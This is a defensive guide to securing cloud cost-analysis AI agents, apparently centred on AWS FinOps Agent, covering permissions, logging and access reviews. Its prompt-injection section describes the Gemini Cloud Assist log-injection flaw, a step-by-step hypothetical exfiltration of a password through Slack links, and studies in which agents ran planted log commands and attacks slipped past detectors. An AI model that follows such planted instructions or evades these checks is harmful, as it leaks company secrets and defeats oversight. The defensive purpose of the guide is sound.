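So the case for broad write access with approval is weak, but approval is still worth adding to a narrow role. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* recommends keeping a person in the loop for changes that are hard to reverse and could have wide effects, such as changes to firewall rules and role assignments. A pull request suits those changes better than a button in a chat window, because it gives reviewers more time and lets a second engineer check the change. Cost problems can usually wait for this review. In the example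 company, each day of waiting to repair the NAT gateway costs $85.50.

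## Hidden instructions and the routes by which data leaves

A cost assistant with a read-only role still has to send its findings somewhere. If an attacker can influence what the assistant writes or where it sends those findings, private data can leave the company without any change to the infrastructure.

The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI system reads and the model follows them as if its user had written them. AWS says on its security blog that a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data in the same input. The cloud's permission checks don't catch the attack, because the assistant makes only calls that its role allows.

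### Who can write what the assistant reads

| Source | Who can put text in it |
|---|---|
| Application and web server logs | Anyone who can send the application a request |
| Storage access logs | Anyone who requests a file, because the requester chooses the name in the request |
| CloudTrail change records | Mostly people and programs with access to the company's AWS accounts |
| Tags and resource names | Employees, contractors and deployment tools |
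| Jira issues | Everyone who can write in the project, perhaps including customers |
| VPC Flow Logs | Nobody, because the records contain only numbers and fixed codes |

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists file names, request parameters and user-agent strings among the log fields outsiders control. A user-agent string is the text a browser uses to identify itself, and the sender can set it to anything. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) adds domain-name lookups and the usernames people type when they log in.

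The eight-action policy for the NAT gateway investigation gives outsiders almost no way to get text to the model. It allows log searches only in flow logs, and nearly all the other text comes from people who already work in the account. FinOps Agent's documented policy allows searches of every log group, so text that a visitor typed into the company's website can reach the model.

Insiders can also plant instructions. An engineer who isn't allowed to see the finance department's costs may still be able to tag a machine that the finance agent will look at. AWS warns that authorised users of an account may be able to alter the logs and tags that its DevOps Agent reads.

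### A flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes a working attack on a commercial assistant. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, put instructions in the user-agent string of a web request, which Google Cloud logged. When a user asked Cloud Assist about the logs, the model followed the instructions and could display a convincing link to a phishing site. Even a routine question, such as which function ran last, was enough to make the model read the entry. The user saw the planted text only after opening the entry's additional details.

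SC Media's *Trio of Google Gemini vulnerabilities uncovered* reports that an attacker could also have used the flaw to query sensitive cloud resources.

Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Cloud Assist no longer shows clickable links in its log summaries. The fix closed a route by which data could leave, but it didn't stop the model from reading instructions in the logs.

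### How data leaves without a write permission

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* warns against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Suppose the example company gives its own assistant ReadOnlyAccess and lets it post to Slack. A leak could happen like this:

1. A stranger sends the company's website a request that contains hidden instructions, and the website logs it.
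2. An employee asks why logging charges rose, so the assistant searches that log.
3. The model follows the instructions and reads a password from Parameter Store, which its role allows.
4. It builds the password into a link and posts the link to Slack. When somebody clicks it, or Slack fetches a preview of the page, the password reaches the stranger's server.

None of these steps changes an AWS resource. The role's policy governs calls to AWS, but the assistant posts to Slack with separate credentials that the policy doesn't cover.

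Slack is only one of several outward channels:

| Channel | How data can leave |
|---|---|
| Chat answers | The user may see data they have no permission to read, and a link or image can carry data to an outside server |
| Tickets | Everyone in the project can read them, and the ticketing system may email copies |
| Messages | All members of the channel can read them, including guests from other companies |
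| Generated reports | People forward the files, and an HTML file can load content from an outside server when somebody opens it |
| Web requests | The address that the assistant fetches can itself contain data |
| Connected tools | Whoever runs the tool receives everything the assistant enters into it |

Some AWS reads can send data out, just as a web request can. If the role can open files in any bucket, the assistant might request a file from a stranger's bucket and put private data in the file name, which the stranger can log. A policy that allows reads only from the company's own buckets prevents this.

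### FinOps Agent's approval rules

AWS gives FinOps Agent three actions that affect outside systems. During the preview, they need approval as follows:

| Action | Chat or on-demand task | Scheduled or event-based automation |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Jira issue | Approval required | No approval |
| Add a Jira comment | Approval required | No approval |
| Post to Slack | No approval | No approval |

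Before creating a Jira issue, the agent shows the user the project, summary and description. Before adding a comment, it shows the target issue and the text. The user can then confirm or revise the action. For an automation, the person who sets it up authorises its Jira actions in advance.

AWS restricts where the agent can send data more tightly than what it can send. Each connection covers one Jira project or one Slack channel, and an agent can have at most two connections of each type. The agent doesn't read Slack messages, so nobody can plant instructions there, but it does read issues in the connected Jira projects, including their labels.

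The approval rules may have a gap. Users create automations by describing them in chat, and AWS doesn't list this among the actions that need approval. Hidden instructions might therefore lead the agent to create an automation that writes to Jira without approval. A company that relies on Jira approval should test whether this can happen and regularly check the agent's list of automations. It should also check the agent's memory, which carries preferences and the outcomes of past investigations into later sessions and could carry a planted instruction too.

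### An investigation that posts by itself

AWS's guide shows how to make FinOps Agent investigate each cost anomaly and post a summary to Slack. A rule in EventBridge, an AWS service that passes events between programs, starts each investigation. Nobody reads the summary before the agent posts it, and the agent can't edit or delete it afterwards.

Suppose the example company sends these summaries to a channel that all its employees and several contractors can read. Even without an attack, they could learn from the post about the NAT gateway which account holds the order database and which engineer deleted the endpoint. If a log contained hidden instructions, the post could include anything else the agent can read.

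An outsider may also be able to trigger the investigation by repeatedly downloading large files from the company's website, which raises the company's data-transfer charges. The agent may then read the log of those downloads. AWS suggests a threshold, such as $1,000, to keep the team's attention on large changes. A threshold also slows the outsider down, but it doesn't control what the agent posts.

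Using a small channel whose members are already allowed to see the costs limits the harm. If more people need to know, the company can keep the agent disconnected from Slack, have it save its report in the web application, and let a person post a short summary.

### AWS's protections for DevOps Agent

In June 2026, AWS's security page for DevOps Agent listed four safeguards against prompt injection. They differ in what enforces them:

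| Safeguard | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| The agent's tools can't change resources, except to open tickets and support cases | The limits AWS builds into the tools |
| The agent works only within the accounts and roles that the customer gives it | Permissions |
| "AI Safety Level 3" protections detect and block injection | Classifiers |
| The agent can't alter entries in its journal, the record of its reasoning and actions | Restrictions on editing the record |

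Permissions restrict the assistant however convincing the hidden text is. A classifier only estimates whether text is an attack, so it can miss some attacks. The journal helps people investigate a leak but doesn't prevent one.

AWS changed the first safeguard in August by letting operators approve infrastructure changes. The safeguard also has exceptions for tickets and support cases, which can carry data out.

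Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 protections mainly to stop people from using its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. So customers should ask AWS which classifier checks logs for hidden instructions and how often it misses them.

AWS leaves these duties to customers:

- Control who can use the agent, and keep its roles narrow.
- Limit who can write to the systems that feed it, and make sure that their data is trustworthy.
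- Secure any MCP servers they connect to it, and give those servers read-only access.
- Remove personal data from logs.

AWS adds that any web page on the agent's list of permitted addresses could contain instructions meant to manipulate the agent, so the list should contain only trusted sources.

Visitors to a public website write part of its logs, so the company that runs it can't guarantee that the logs are trustworthy, but it can deny the agent access to them.

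### Tests on operations assistants

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes attacks on two types of operations agent running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attackers, who could use only the public interfaces of three test applications, sent requests that caused errors. The logs recorded the text of these requests, which gave a plausible but false explanation of the fault and suggested a harmful fix. The agents proposed the harmful fix in 90% of 180 trials.

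The researchers also tried ten standard injection prompts on the configuration that was easiest to attack, and all of them failed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* likewise found that direct orders to ignore earlier instructions no longer work on current models. An attack that resembles ordinary technical advice is much harder for a model to recognise.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 32 malicious entries in logs and similar cloud records, with five trials per entry. When the prompt let the models investigate and fix problems, they ran the planted command verbatim in between 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When the prompt told them not to execute fixes, the rate was below 2% for seven models, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials. Telling a model not to execute fixes therefore helps, but it doesn't replace withholding the permission to execute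 them.

Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the first set of trials. Shah's software intercepted every command, so nothing was damaged.

Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 log entries and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text without the log formatting around it. AWS's filter didn't inspect tool results. Pasquini and colleagues also got past three detectors, including Microsoft's.

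Neither study tested FinOps Agent or DevOps Agent, and newer models may resist these attacks better. Both studies also gave the agents tools for running commands, which a read-only cost assistant shouldn't have. Such an assistant couldn't carry out a harmful fix, but it could recommend one. Pasquini and colleagues found that the agents often added accurate details to the false explanation, such as the installed software version, which would probably make an engineer more likely to believe it.

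The same researchers propose a defence that probes an application to find which log fields outsiders can fill, then strips the text from those fields before the agent sees it. They report that this blocked the attacks without affecting the agents' normal work. It should suit cost investigations, which depend more on volumes and times than on what visitors typed. However, it looks for text that enters through public interfaces, so it would probably miss an instruction that an employee put in a tag.

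### Limiting tool calls with Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. It checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs, and blocks calls that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program compares the old and new rules logically. It applies changes that only narrow the agent's access, but any change that allows something new needs approval.

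For the NAT gateway question, the first rules might allow only Cost Explorer queries. Once the bill showed which account was responsible, the model could propose a search of that account's flow logs. The search would widen the agent's access, so somebody would have to approve it.

The researchers used two sets of simulated attacks. AgentDojo covers office and personal tasks such as email, banking and travel, and ASB covers ten other kinds of agent.

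| Test | Successful attacks without Progent | Successful attacks with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

These results are fairly conservative because the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report little or no loss in completed tasks. Agents completed fewer tasks under two stricter designs, one that kept the initial rules fixed and an older defence that removed whole tools. Fixed rules would probably reduce completion more in a cost investigation than in these tasks, because it is harder to tell from the question which calls the agent will need.

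Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only the text of an answer. One of its example rules allows Slack messages to only one person but doesn't restrict their content, so private data could still reach that person. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that hostile text in tool results may lead the update process to loosen them. The approval step should catch such loosening, but it has the weaknesses of any human approval.

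### Controls that least privilege offers

Logs and files contain private data and expose the model to text written by other people, so removing the assistant's permission to read their contents reduces both risks. If the cause of a problem might appear only in a log, an engineer can read the log and tell the assistant what it contains.

Limiting the assistant to fixed destinations prevents it from sending data straight to a stranger. A company that runs its own assistant can use network rules to allow connections only to the cloud provider, the model and the chosen ticketing or messaging system. The company should also display links as plain text and turn off previews. Private data can still reach the permitted channel, so everyone in that channel should be allowed to see everything the assistant can read.

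The third control separates access to sensitive data from the ability to send messages. With FinOps Agent, the company could give the finance department's agent no Slack or Jira connection, and let a second agent with a much narrower role post each team's costs. AWS allows only one agent per account and region by default, so the company would need a higher limit or a second account.

A company that builds its own assistant can go further and let an ordinary program send the messages. The assistant would fill in a few fields, which the program would check and insert into a template. For the NAT gateway, the message might give the account number, the service, the daily increase of $85.50 and a link to a report that requires sign-in. If the program accepts only known account numbers, services from a list and plausible amounts, and creates the link itself, no field will accept a password.

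## What the logs record about the assistant's access

If data leaks in spite of these controls, the company has to find out what the assistant read and who asked it to. Three records can help:

| Record | What it establishes | What it lacks | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that people make to the assistant | Who sent a message, created a task or approved an action, and when | The words of the message | The company |
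| Calls that the assistant makes to cloud services | Which data it asked for, when, and under which role | The data itself, and the reason for the call | The company |
| Agent journal | The conversation, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results | Confirmation from an independent source | The vendor |

For FinOps Agent, the first two records are in CloudTrail. AWS stores the journal on its own infrastructure.

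Suppose the engineer asks FinOps Agent why network charges rose. Her message produces a `CreateTurn` event in CloudTrail under the operator role. When the agent looks at the bill, CloudTrail records a `GetCostAndUsage` event under the agent role. Her question, the model's hypotheses and the figures it received are only in the journal, because AWS doesn't log reasoning, tool calls or conversation text in CloudTrail. CloudTrail also doesn't record the agent's Slack posts, because they aren't calls to AWS. The results of those posts are in the agent's task history.

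AWS lists the FinOps Agent calls that CloudTrail records, such as sending a message, creating an automation, accepting a request and downloading a report. The list leaves out `GetTurn` and `ListTurns`, which presumably return earlier messages, and `DeleteArtifact`, which deletes a report. But AWS says on the same page that CloudTrail captures every FinOps Agent call, so the list may be incomplete. An administrator can check by opening an old conversation, deleting a test report and seeing whether CloudTrail records both actions.

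Of the three records, only the journal can show why the assistant made a call. Its explanations need some caution because the model wrote them, and a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. The journal's tool calls and results are better evidence, and an investigator can check the calls against CloudTrail. If CloudTrail shows a call under the agent role that is missing from the journal, either the journal is incomplete or something else used the role.

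### How source identity names the user

All users of a FinOps agent share its two roles, so the role in a CloudTrail event doesn't show which user was responsible. AWS identifies the user through the session's source identity, which for FinOps Agent is the user's unique identifier in IAM. Every event from the session includes this identifier, so searching for it finds both the messages the user sent and the calls the agent made in response.

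According to AWS, if a role's trust policy lacks `sts:SetSourceIdentity`, the service can still assume the role, but the events have no source identity. The agent keeps answering questions, so the administrator sees no error about the missing permission.

Each role has its own trust policy, so an administrator could make this mistake in one and not the other. If only the agent role lacks the permission, CloudTrail still shows who sent each message, and an investigator can match messages to calls by time. This becomes guesswork when two people use the agent at once. If both roles lack it, an investigator can't tell the users apart in CloudTrail.

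The label may also not identify a single person. AWS says the identifier begins with `AIDA` for IAM users and `AROA` for assumed roles. Everyone who signs in through the same role has the same `AROA` identifier. AWS normally tells their sessions apart by adding a colon and a session name, but a source identity can't contain a colon. If forty engineers sign in through one role, their questions may therefore all carry the same label. A company can test this by having two of them each ask a question and comparing the events. If the labels match, the company could give separate roles to people who handle sensitive costs.

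Companies should also keep a list of which identifier belongs to whom, because once an administrator deletes an IAM user, it is hard to find out whose identifier appears in older events.

### Which identity a scheduled task carries

AWS's guide says that the service sets a source identity when it acts on behalf of a web application user. It doesn't explain which source identity a scheduled or event-based task carries, and such a task may start when nobody is using the application.

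An automated task might carry the identifier of the person who created it. The log would then attribute its overnight calls to that person, even if they were asleep or had since left the company. Or the task might have no source identity, in which case searching the logs by user would miss everything the agent did on its own.

An administrator can settle this by scheduling a harmless cost report and checking the events it produces. Until then, a search for an agent's activity should use the agent role as well as the user's identifier. If the operator role's trust policy allows source identities, the `CreateAutomation` event should identify whoever set up the automation.

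A trust policy can also require the service to provide a source identity when it assumes the role. This would expose a missing identity at once, but it would also block scheduled tasks that don't have one.

### One CloudTrail event, field by field

Suppose FinOps Agent runs in account `444455556666`, where the engineer deleted the S3 endpoint. One of its calls looks for that deletion. This invented event is shortened, and real values may differ in detail:

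```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-09-04T09:14:07Z",
  "eventSource": "cloudtrail.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "LookupEvents",
  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "sourceIPAddress": "finops-agent.amazonaws.com",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::444455556666:assumed-role/FinOpsAgentRole/EXAMPLE",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sourceIdentity": "AIDAEXAMPLE"
    }
  },
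  "requestParameters": {
    "lookupAttributes": [
      {
        "attributeKey": "EventName",
        "attributeValue": "DeleteVpcEndpoints"
      }
    ]
  },
  "responseElements": null,
  "readOnly": true,
  "eventCategory": "Management"
}
```

| Field | Meaning in this event |
|---|---|
| `eventTime` | The call reached AWS at 9:14 on a Friday morning, in universal time. |
| `eventSource`, `eventName` | The agent searched CloudTrail's own event history. |
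| `awsRegion` | The search covered Northern Virginia only. |
| `sourceIPAddress` | The call came from the FinOps Agent service, so AWS shows the service's name where a person's network address would be. |
| `userIdentity.arn` | The service was using the agent role in this account. |
| `sourceIdentity` | It was working for the user with this identifier. |
| `requestParameters` | It asked for deletions of network endpoints. |
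| `responseElements` | CloudTrail leaves this empty for reads, so the event doesn't show what the agent found. |
| `readOnly` | The call changed nothing. |
| `eventCategory` | This is a management event, which CloudTrail records by default. |

If AWS had refused the call, the event would also have an `errorCode` such as `AccessDenied`.

The event shows that the agent searched for deleted endpoints while working for this user, but not that she asked for the search. She may have asked only about the bill, with the model adding the search for deletions. If the model had followed instructions hidden in a log to read something else, that call would carry her identifier too. An investigator should read the journal before blaming the person named in `sourceIdentity`.

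Saved searches for `FinOpsAgentRole` may need updating, because some of the agent's calls may now appear under a different role name. IAMTrail's *AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy* (2026) lists a new AWS policy for the agent, dated 20 November, with 239 actions. AWS usually gives names like this to policies for service-linked roles, which AWS manages and customers can't edit. In August, AWS said FinOps Agent didn't support service-linked roles, but it may have introduced one since.

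### What CloudTrail leaves out by default

CloudTrail divides most calls into management events and data events. Management events are operations on resources, such as listing machines or deleting an endpoint. Data events are operations on the data inside resources, such as opening an S3 file or reading an item from a DynamoDB table. CloudTrail records management events from the day a customer opens an account, but it records data events only if the customer switches that on.

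Some content reads, such as reading a password from Parameter Store, are management events, so CloudTrail records them by default. AWS also offers CloudWatch metric activity as a type of data event, so the default record may omit the metric reads in the NAT gateway investigation, even though they expose little. AWS lists the CloudWatch actions that CloudTrail supports.

If an assistant with ReadOnlyAccess opened the nightly export in S3, CloudTrail would not record it by default. The company could see that the assistant had permission to open the file, but not whether it did.

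Many companies leave data event logging off because busy systems generate so many events. AWS acknowledges this problem and has added event aggregation, which reduces the amount of data companies send to other systems, and a feature that detects unusual patterns in data events. Aggregated records help investigators spot a sudden rise in file reads, but they need the individual events to establish which file the assistant opened.

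A company can keep the volume down by recording data events only for the assistant's role. This CloudTrail setting records the files that FinOps Agent's role opens or changes in S3:

```json
[
  {
    "Name": "FilesUsedByCostAgent",
    "FieldSelectors": [
      {"Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"]},
      {"Field": "resources.type", "Equals": ["AWS::S3::Object"]},
      {
        "Field": "userIdentity.arn",
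        "StartsWith": [
          "arn:aws:sts::444455556666:assumed-role/FinOpsAgentRole/"
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
]
```

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events. If the company's website serves ten million files a day from S3, recording every read costs $10 a day. Recording only the assistant's reads costs half a cent if it opens 5,000 files. The documented FinOps Agent policy doesn't allow file reads, so for that agent the setting is mainly useful if someone widens the role later.

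Log entries for reads also usually show the request but not the results. For a log search, CloudTrail may show the log group and time range, but it won't show the matching lines. If the company still has the journal, an investigator can find the results there. Otherwise, the investigator can rerun the search, as long as the log group still holds those lines.

Some requests are so broad that the company can learn little from the log about what was exposed. If an attacker had controlled the assistant when it called `lambda:ListFunctions`, the company would have to assume that every password in the region's function settings had leaked, and change them all.

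CloudTrail's event history also keeps management events for only 90 days, separately for each region, and never includes data events. To keep records longer, a company has to create a trail, which copies events to an S3 bucket. According to AWS, a trail created in the console covers all regions by default.

### Telling an agent from the person it works for

Pass-through access has the opposite problem to shared roles, because the log identifies the person but may not show that an assistant made the call. When Amazon Q makes a call for an engineer, the event should contain her identity and an `invokedBy` field set to `q.amazonaws.com`, but a call from a coding assistant on her laptop may look exactly like a command she typed herself.

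Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, proposes a way to separate the two. He divides the problem into three parts: detecting that an agent caused the activity, proving this to the company's identity provider (the service that signs people in), and getting the information into CloudTrail.

Coding agents are fairly easy to detect because they identify themselves when they launch other programs. Claude Code, for example, sets an environment variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and OpenAI's Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. An identity provider can put this information into the token that the user's laptop exchanges for AWS credentials. A recent enhancement to AWS's trusted identity propagation then carries it into CloudTrail. An administrator can see which agent and session made a call, and can look up that session on the laptop.

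Steele's detection step relies on agents generally not hiding their presence. That is reasonable for routine attribution, but an agent that can run shell commands can also clear an environment variable. Hidden instructions might cause it to do so, and its calls could then look like the engineer's. The method is therefore better for understanding ordinary activity than for proving that a person made a particular call.

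AWS is also working on identities for agents. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview feature that distinguishes agents sharing one role and uses CloudTrail to attribute actions to each one. It covers agents on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service and on Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents. AWS bases each identity on information from the service that runs the agent, so the agent doesn't have to identify itself. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* describes AWS IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity.

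Neither article mentions FinOps Agent. These identities may be useful to a company that runs its own assistant on one of the supported services, but they show only which program made a call. The company still needs a source identity or something similar to show which person asked for it.

### What Azure and Google Cloud record

Azure's activity log records changes to resources but omits ordinary reads. For example, it records an assistant restarting a machine but not listing every machine and route table in the subscription. The assistant's own record may therefore be the only evidence of what it looked at, which makes that record more important on Azure than on AWS.

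Google Cloud always logs administrative changes, but it logs reads in Data Access audit logs, which are off by default for most services. These logs cover reads of settings as well as content, so an assistant listing a project's routes normally isn't recorded. BigQuery is the main exception. Its Data Access logs are always on, so a company can see an assistant's queries on its billing export without changing any settings.

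| What the assistant does | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a resource | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Reads a route table | Recorded | Not in the activity log | Only with Data Access logs on |
| Opens a file in storage | Only with data events on | Only with a diagnostic setting on the storage account | Only with Data Access logs on |
| Searches application logs | Check with a test search | Only with query auditing on the workspace | Only with Data Access logs on |
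| How long the provider keeps records by default | 90 days | 90 days | 400 days for changes, 30 for most data access |

Azure's query auditing records the text of a log search and the number of rows it returned, but not the rows themselves. The count still helps an investigator, because a search that returned 40,000 rows of customer requests is more worrying than one that returned none.

### Settings to turn on before the first question

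Cloud providers can't recover events that they didn't record. If a company switches on data events after a suspected leak, it will learn only about later reads. Before an assistant on AWS answers its first question, the company should have:

- a trail that covers every region and keeps events for as long as the company might need them;
- data events for each kind of content that the assistant's role can read;
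- `sts:SetSourceIdentity` in the trust policies of both roles, if the assistant is FinOps Agent.

On Azure, the company needs diagnostic settings for the storage accounts and log workspaces the assistant can access, and an export of the activity log if its 90-day retention is too short. On Google Cloud, it needs Data Access logs for every service the assistant can read, perhaps kept for longer than 30 days.

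The best way to check the logs is for an administrator to ask the assistant a question whose answer is already known, such as the cause of last month's NAT gateway charge, and then look for each of the assistant's calls in the logs. AWS's *Logging AWS Cost Management API calls with AWS CloudTrail* says that CloudTrail captures cost management calls, so the first call of the investigation should be there. If a later call appears in the journal but not in CloudTrail, the administrator needs to change a setting.

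### Who can alter or delete the records

AWS says that DevOps Agent can't alter its journal, which includes all chat messages from the investigation page. If hidden instructions made the agent read a password, they couldn't then make it erase the evidence from the journal. In the data-protection section of the FinOps Agent guide, AWS explains where it stores that agent's history but doesn't say whether the agent can alter it.

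People may still be able to delete a journal that the agent can't edit. During the FinOps Agent preview, users can't delete individual conversations or tasks, but an administrator can delete the whole agent, along with its stored interaction history. CloudTrail would then show who deleted the agent, but the questions, reasoning and results would be gone. Reports are easier to remove, because AWS's sample operator policy lets any user of the web application delete them.

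The company sends its trail to an S3 bucket in a separate AWS account, which protects the logs from both the assistant and the engineers who manage it because neither can access that account. An organisation trail, which the management account sets up for all accounts, works well because administrators of the other accounts can't switch it off. S3 can block deletion for a fixed period, and CloudTrail can write signed digests for checking whether someone has altered the log files.

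The separate log account doesn't contain the agent's reasoning or what the agent read, so it can't replace the journal. If the company has to choose between them, the log account is the better one to start with because it covers every assistant and person, and it still exists after somebody deletes an agent.

A service control policy can protect both kinds of record within the organisation's member accounts:

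```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
    "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
    "cloudtrail:UpdateTrail",
    "cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors",
    "finops-agent:DeleteAgentSpace"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/log-administrators"
    }
  }
}
```

The first four actions could stop a trail, delete it, redirect it or switch off its data events. The last one deletes a FinOps agent and its history. Only the log administrators keep these permissions, so the company shouldn't let an assistant use their role.

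The journal creates a privacy risk because it stores tool results. If the agent searched a log that contained a customer's address, the journal may hold a copy. FinOps Agent doesn't let users delete a single conversation, so if the customer asks the company to erase the address, the company may have to delete the agent and lose the history of every other investigation. AWS also says the preview isn't yet in scope for its compliance programmes. A company with strict duties over personal data therefore has another reason to keep the agent away from such logs, or to wait until AWS lets it delete single conversations.

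## Reviewing access and removing unused permissions

An access review compares the calls an assistant has made with the permissions it holds. The reviewer looks for calls that nobody can explain and removes permissions the assistant doesn't need.

Suppose the example company reviews FinOps Agent a week after the NAT gateway investigation. The agent runs in account `444455556666` with AWS's documented policy, plus the denial that limits its log searches to the flow logs.

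### Choosing a query tool

AWS closed CloudTrail Lake, its service for storing and querying CloudTrail events, to new customers on 31 May 2026, according to its *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS will provide only critical bug fixes and security updates. If a customer set it up account by account, it won't collect events from accounts that join the organisation later, so a review would miss any calls an assistant makes in those accounts.

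Trails are unaffected. The example company already sends its trail to an S3 bucket, where Athena can query the files with SQL, the standard database query language. AWS recommends CloudWatch as the replacement for Lake. CloudWatch can also raise alerts between reviews, but the company has to turn on collection separately in each region.

### Four queries

These Athena queries assume a table called `cloudtrail_logs` with a date partition called `log_day`, which lets Athena scan only the days it needs. The table must include the `sourceidentity` field, which the administrator may have to add to AWS's sample table definition. A view that contains only the agent role's calls keeps the queries short:

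```sql
CREATE VIEW agent_calls AS
SELECT log_day, eventtime, eventsource, eventname, awsregion,
       sourceipaddress, errorcode, requestparameters,
       useridentity.sessioncontext.sourceidentity AS requester
FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE useridentity.sessioncontext.sessionissuer.arn =
      'arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/FinOpsAgentRole';
```

If the creation wizard made the role, its ARN also contains `service-role/` before the name.

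This query lists every call in the first week of September:

```sql
SELECT * FROM agent_calls
WHERE log_day BETWEEN '2026/09/01' AND '2026/09/07'
ORDER BY eventtime;
```

This one groups the same calls by requester and service:

```sql
SELECT requester, eventsource, eventname, count(*) AS calls
FROM agent_calls
WHERE log_day BETWEEN '2026/09/01' AND '2026/09/07'
GROUP BY requester, eventsource, eventname;
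```

To find refused calls, the query looks for two kinds of error, because EC2 words its refusals differently from most services:

```sql
SELECT eventtime, requester, eventname, requestparameters
FROM agent_calls
WHERE log_day BETWEEN '2026/09/01' AND '2026/09/07'
  AND (errorcode LIKE '%AccessDenied%'
       OR errorcode LIKE '%UnauthorizedOperation%');
```

The last query finds actions that the role had never used before September:

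```sql
SELECT eventsource, eventname, min(log_day) AS first_used
FROM agent_calls
GROUP BY eventsource, eventname
HAVING min(log_day) >= '2026/09/01';
```

It searches the whole trail, so if the company created the trail in late August, almost everything will look new.

Some missing permissions never cause a refused call. According to the AWS user guide (2026), if FinOps Agent lacks access to a data source, it disables the tools that depend on that source and mentions the limitation in its answer. The reviewer should therefore check the agent's answers as well as its refused calls.

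### Expected and unexpected calls

This invented table combines the results for the week. `AIDAEXAMPLE` is the engineer who asked about the NAT gateway.

| Requester | Call | Calls | Refused | First used | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `AIDAEXAMPLE` | Cost Explorer `GetCostAndUsage` | 6 | 0 | June | Expected |
| `AIDAEXAMPLE` | CloudTrail `LookupEvents` | 2 | 0 | June | Expected |
| `AIDAEXAMPLE` | EC2 `DescribeInstances` | 1 | 0 | June | Expected |
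| `AIDAEXAMPLE` | CloudWatch Logs `StartQuery` | 3 | 1 | June | Explain the refusal |
| `AIDAEXAMPLE` | Lambda `ListFunctions20150331` | 1 | 0 | 4 September | Explain |
| None | Cost Explorer `GetAnomalies` | 7 | 0 | June | Expected if the daily cost report runs without a source identity |
| None | RDS `DescribeDBInstances` | 14 | 0 | June | Explain |

The number in the Lambda row is part of CloudTrail's event name for `lambda:ListFunctions`. Event names and permission names don't always match, so a script that copies event names into a policy can add permissions that don't exist.

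The database row is the most worrying, although the searches for refused calls and new actions both miss it. The agent often describes a database, but here it listed the databases in 14 regions early on a Sunday morning, even though the company runs everything in one region. An alert for any region the role doesn't normally use would have caught this the same day.

### Matching calls against the journal

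For each API call that needs an explanation, the reviewer looks through the agent's conversations and tasks for a tool call made at the same time with the same inputs. CloudTrail records times in UTC, which may differ from the times shown in the web application. The number of API calls and tool calls needn't match, because one tool call can produce several API calls when a long list arrives in pages.

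Suppose the journal shows that the model found the machine named `nightly-export` and then tried to search that job's log. Then the refused `StartQuery` was that search, and the denial worked as intended.

The model made the Lambda call to check whether a function had caused the charge, since functions on a private network can send traffic through a NAT gateway. That was a good reason, but the call also returned every function's environment variables, so the reason alone isn't enough to justify letting the role keep the permission.

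The journal has no entry for the database calls. The reviewer should compare their `sourceipaddress` with that of the agent's ordinary calls. If the addresses differ, somebody else may have obtained the role's credentials, and the company should revoke the role's current sessions and check its trust policy. If they match, the FinOps Agent service probably made the calls, and the company should ask AWS why the journal doesn't show them.

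### Deriving a smaller policy from recorded use

The documented FinOps Agent policy allows 73 actions for reading data, and the NAT gateway investigation needs at most nine of them. Removing the other 64 would be a mistake, because the next question may be about idle disks and require some of them. The reviewer needs a longer record of the agent's activity to judge which permissions are unused.

*Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS tool that can write a policy from an identity's recent activity, but warns that the result may be too strict. Azure and Google Cloud have their own tools for finding unused permissions.

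| Tool | What it provides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AWS last-accessed data | When a role last tried to use a service and, for many services, a particular action | It counts refused attempts as use and doesn't show which resource the role wanted |
| Access Analyzer's policy generation | A draft policy based on up to 90 days of CloudTrail events | Data events, such as file reads, and anything the role needs less than once a quarter |
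| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Warnings about identities that hold more permissions than they use | Probably many reads, because Azure's activity log omits them |
| Google Cloud's IAM recommender | A smaller role based on about 90 days of use | Rare tasks; it may also keep permissions that a model predicts the identity will need |

On AWS, a generated policy may leave out `cloudwatch:GetMetricData`, the call used to identify the busy gateway, because CloudTrail treats metric reads as data events. On Azure, the agent's own record is probably a better guide to which permissions a read-only assistant uses.

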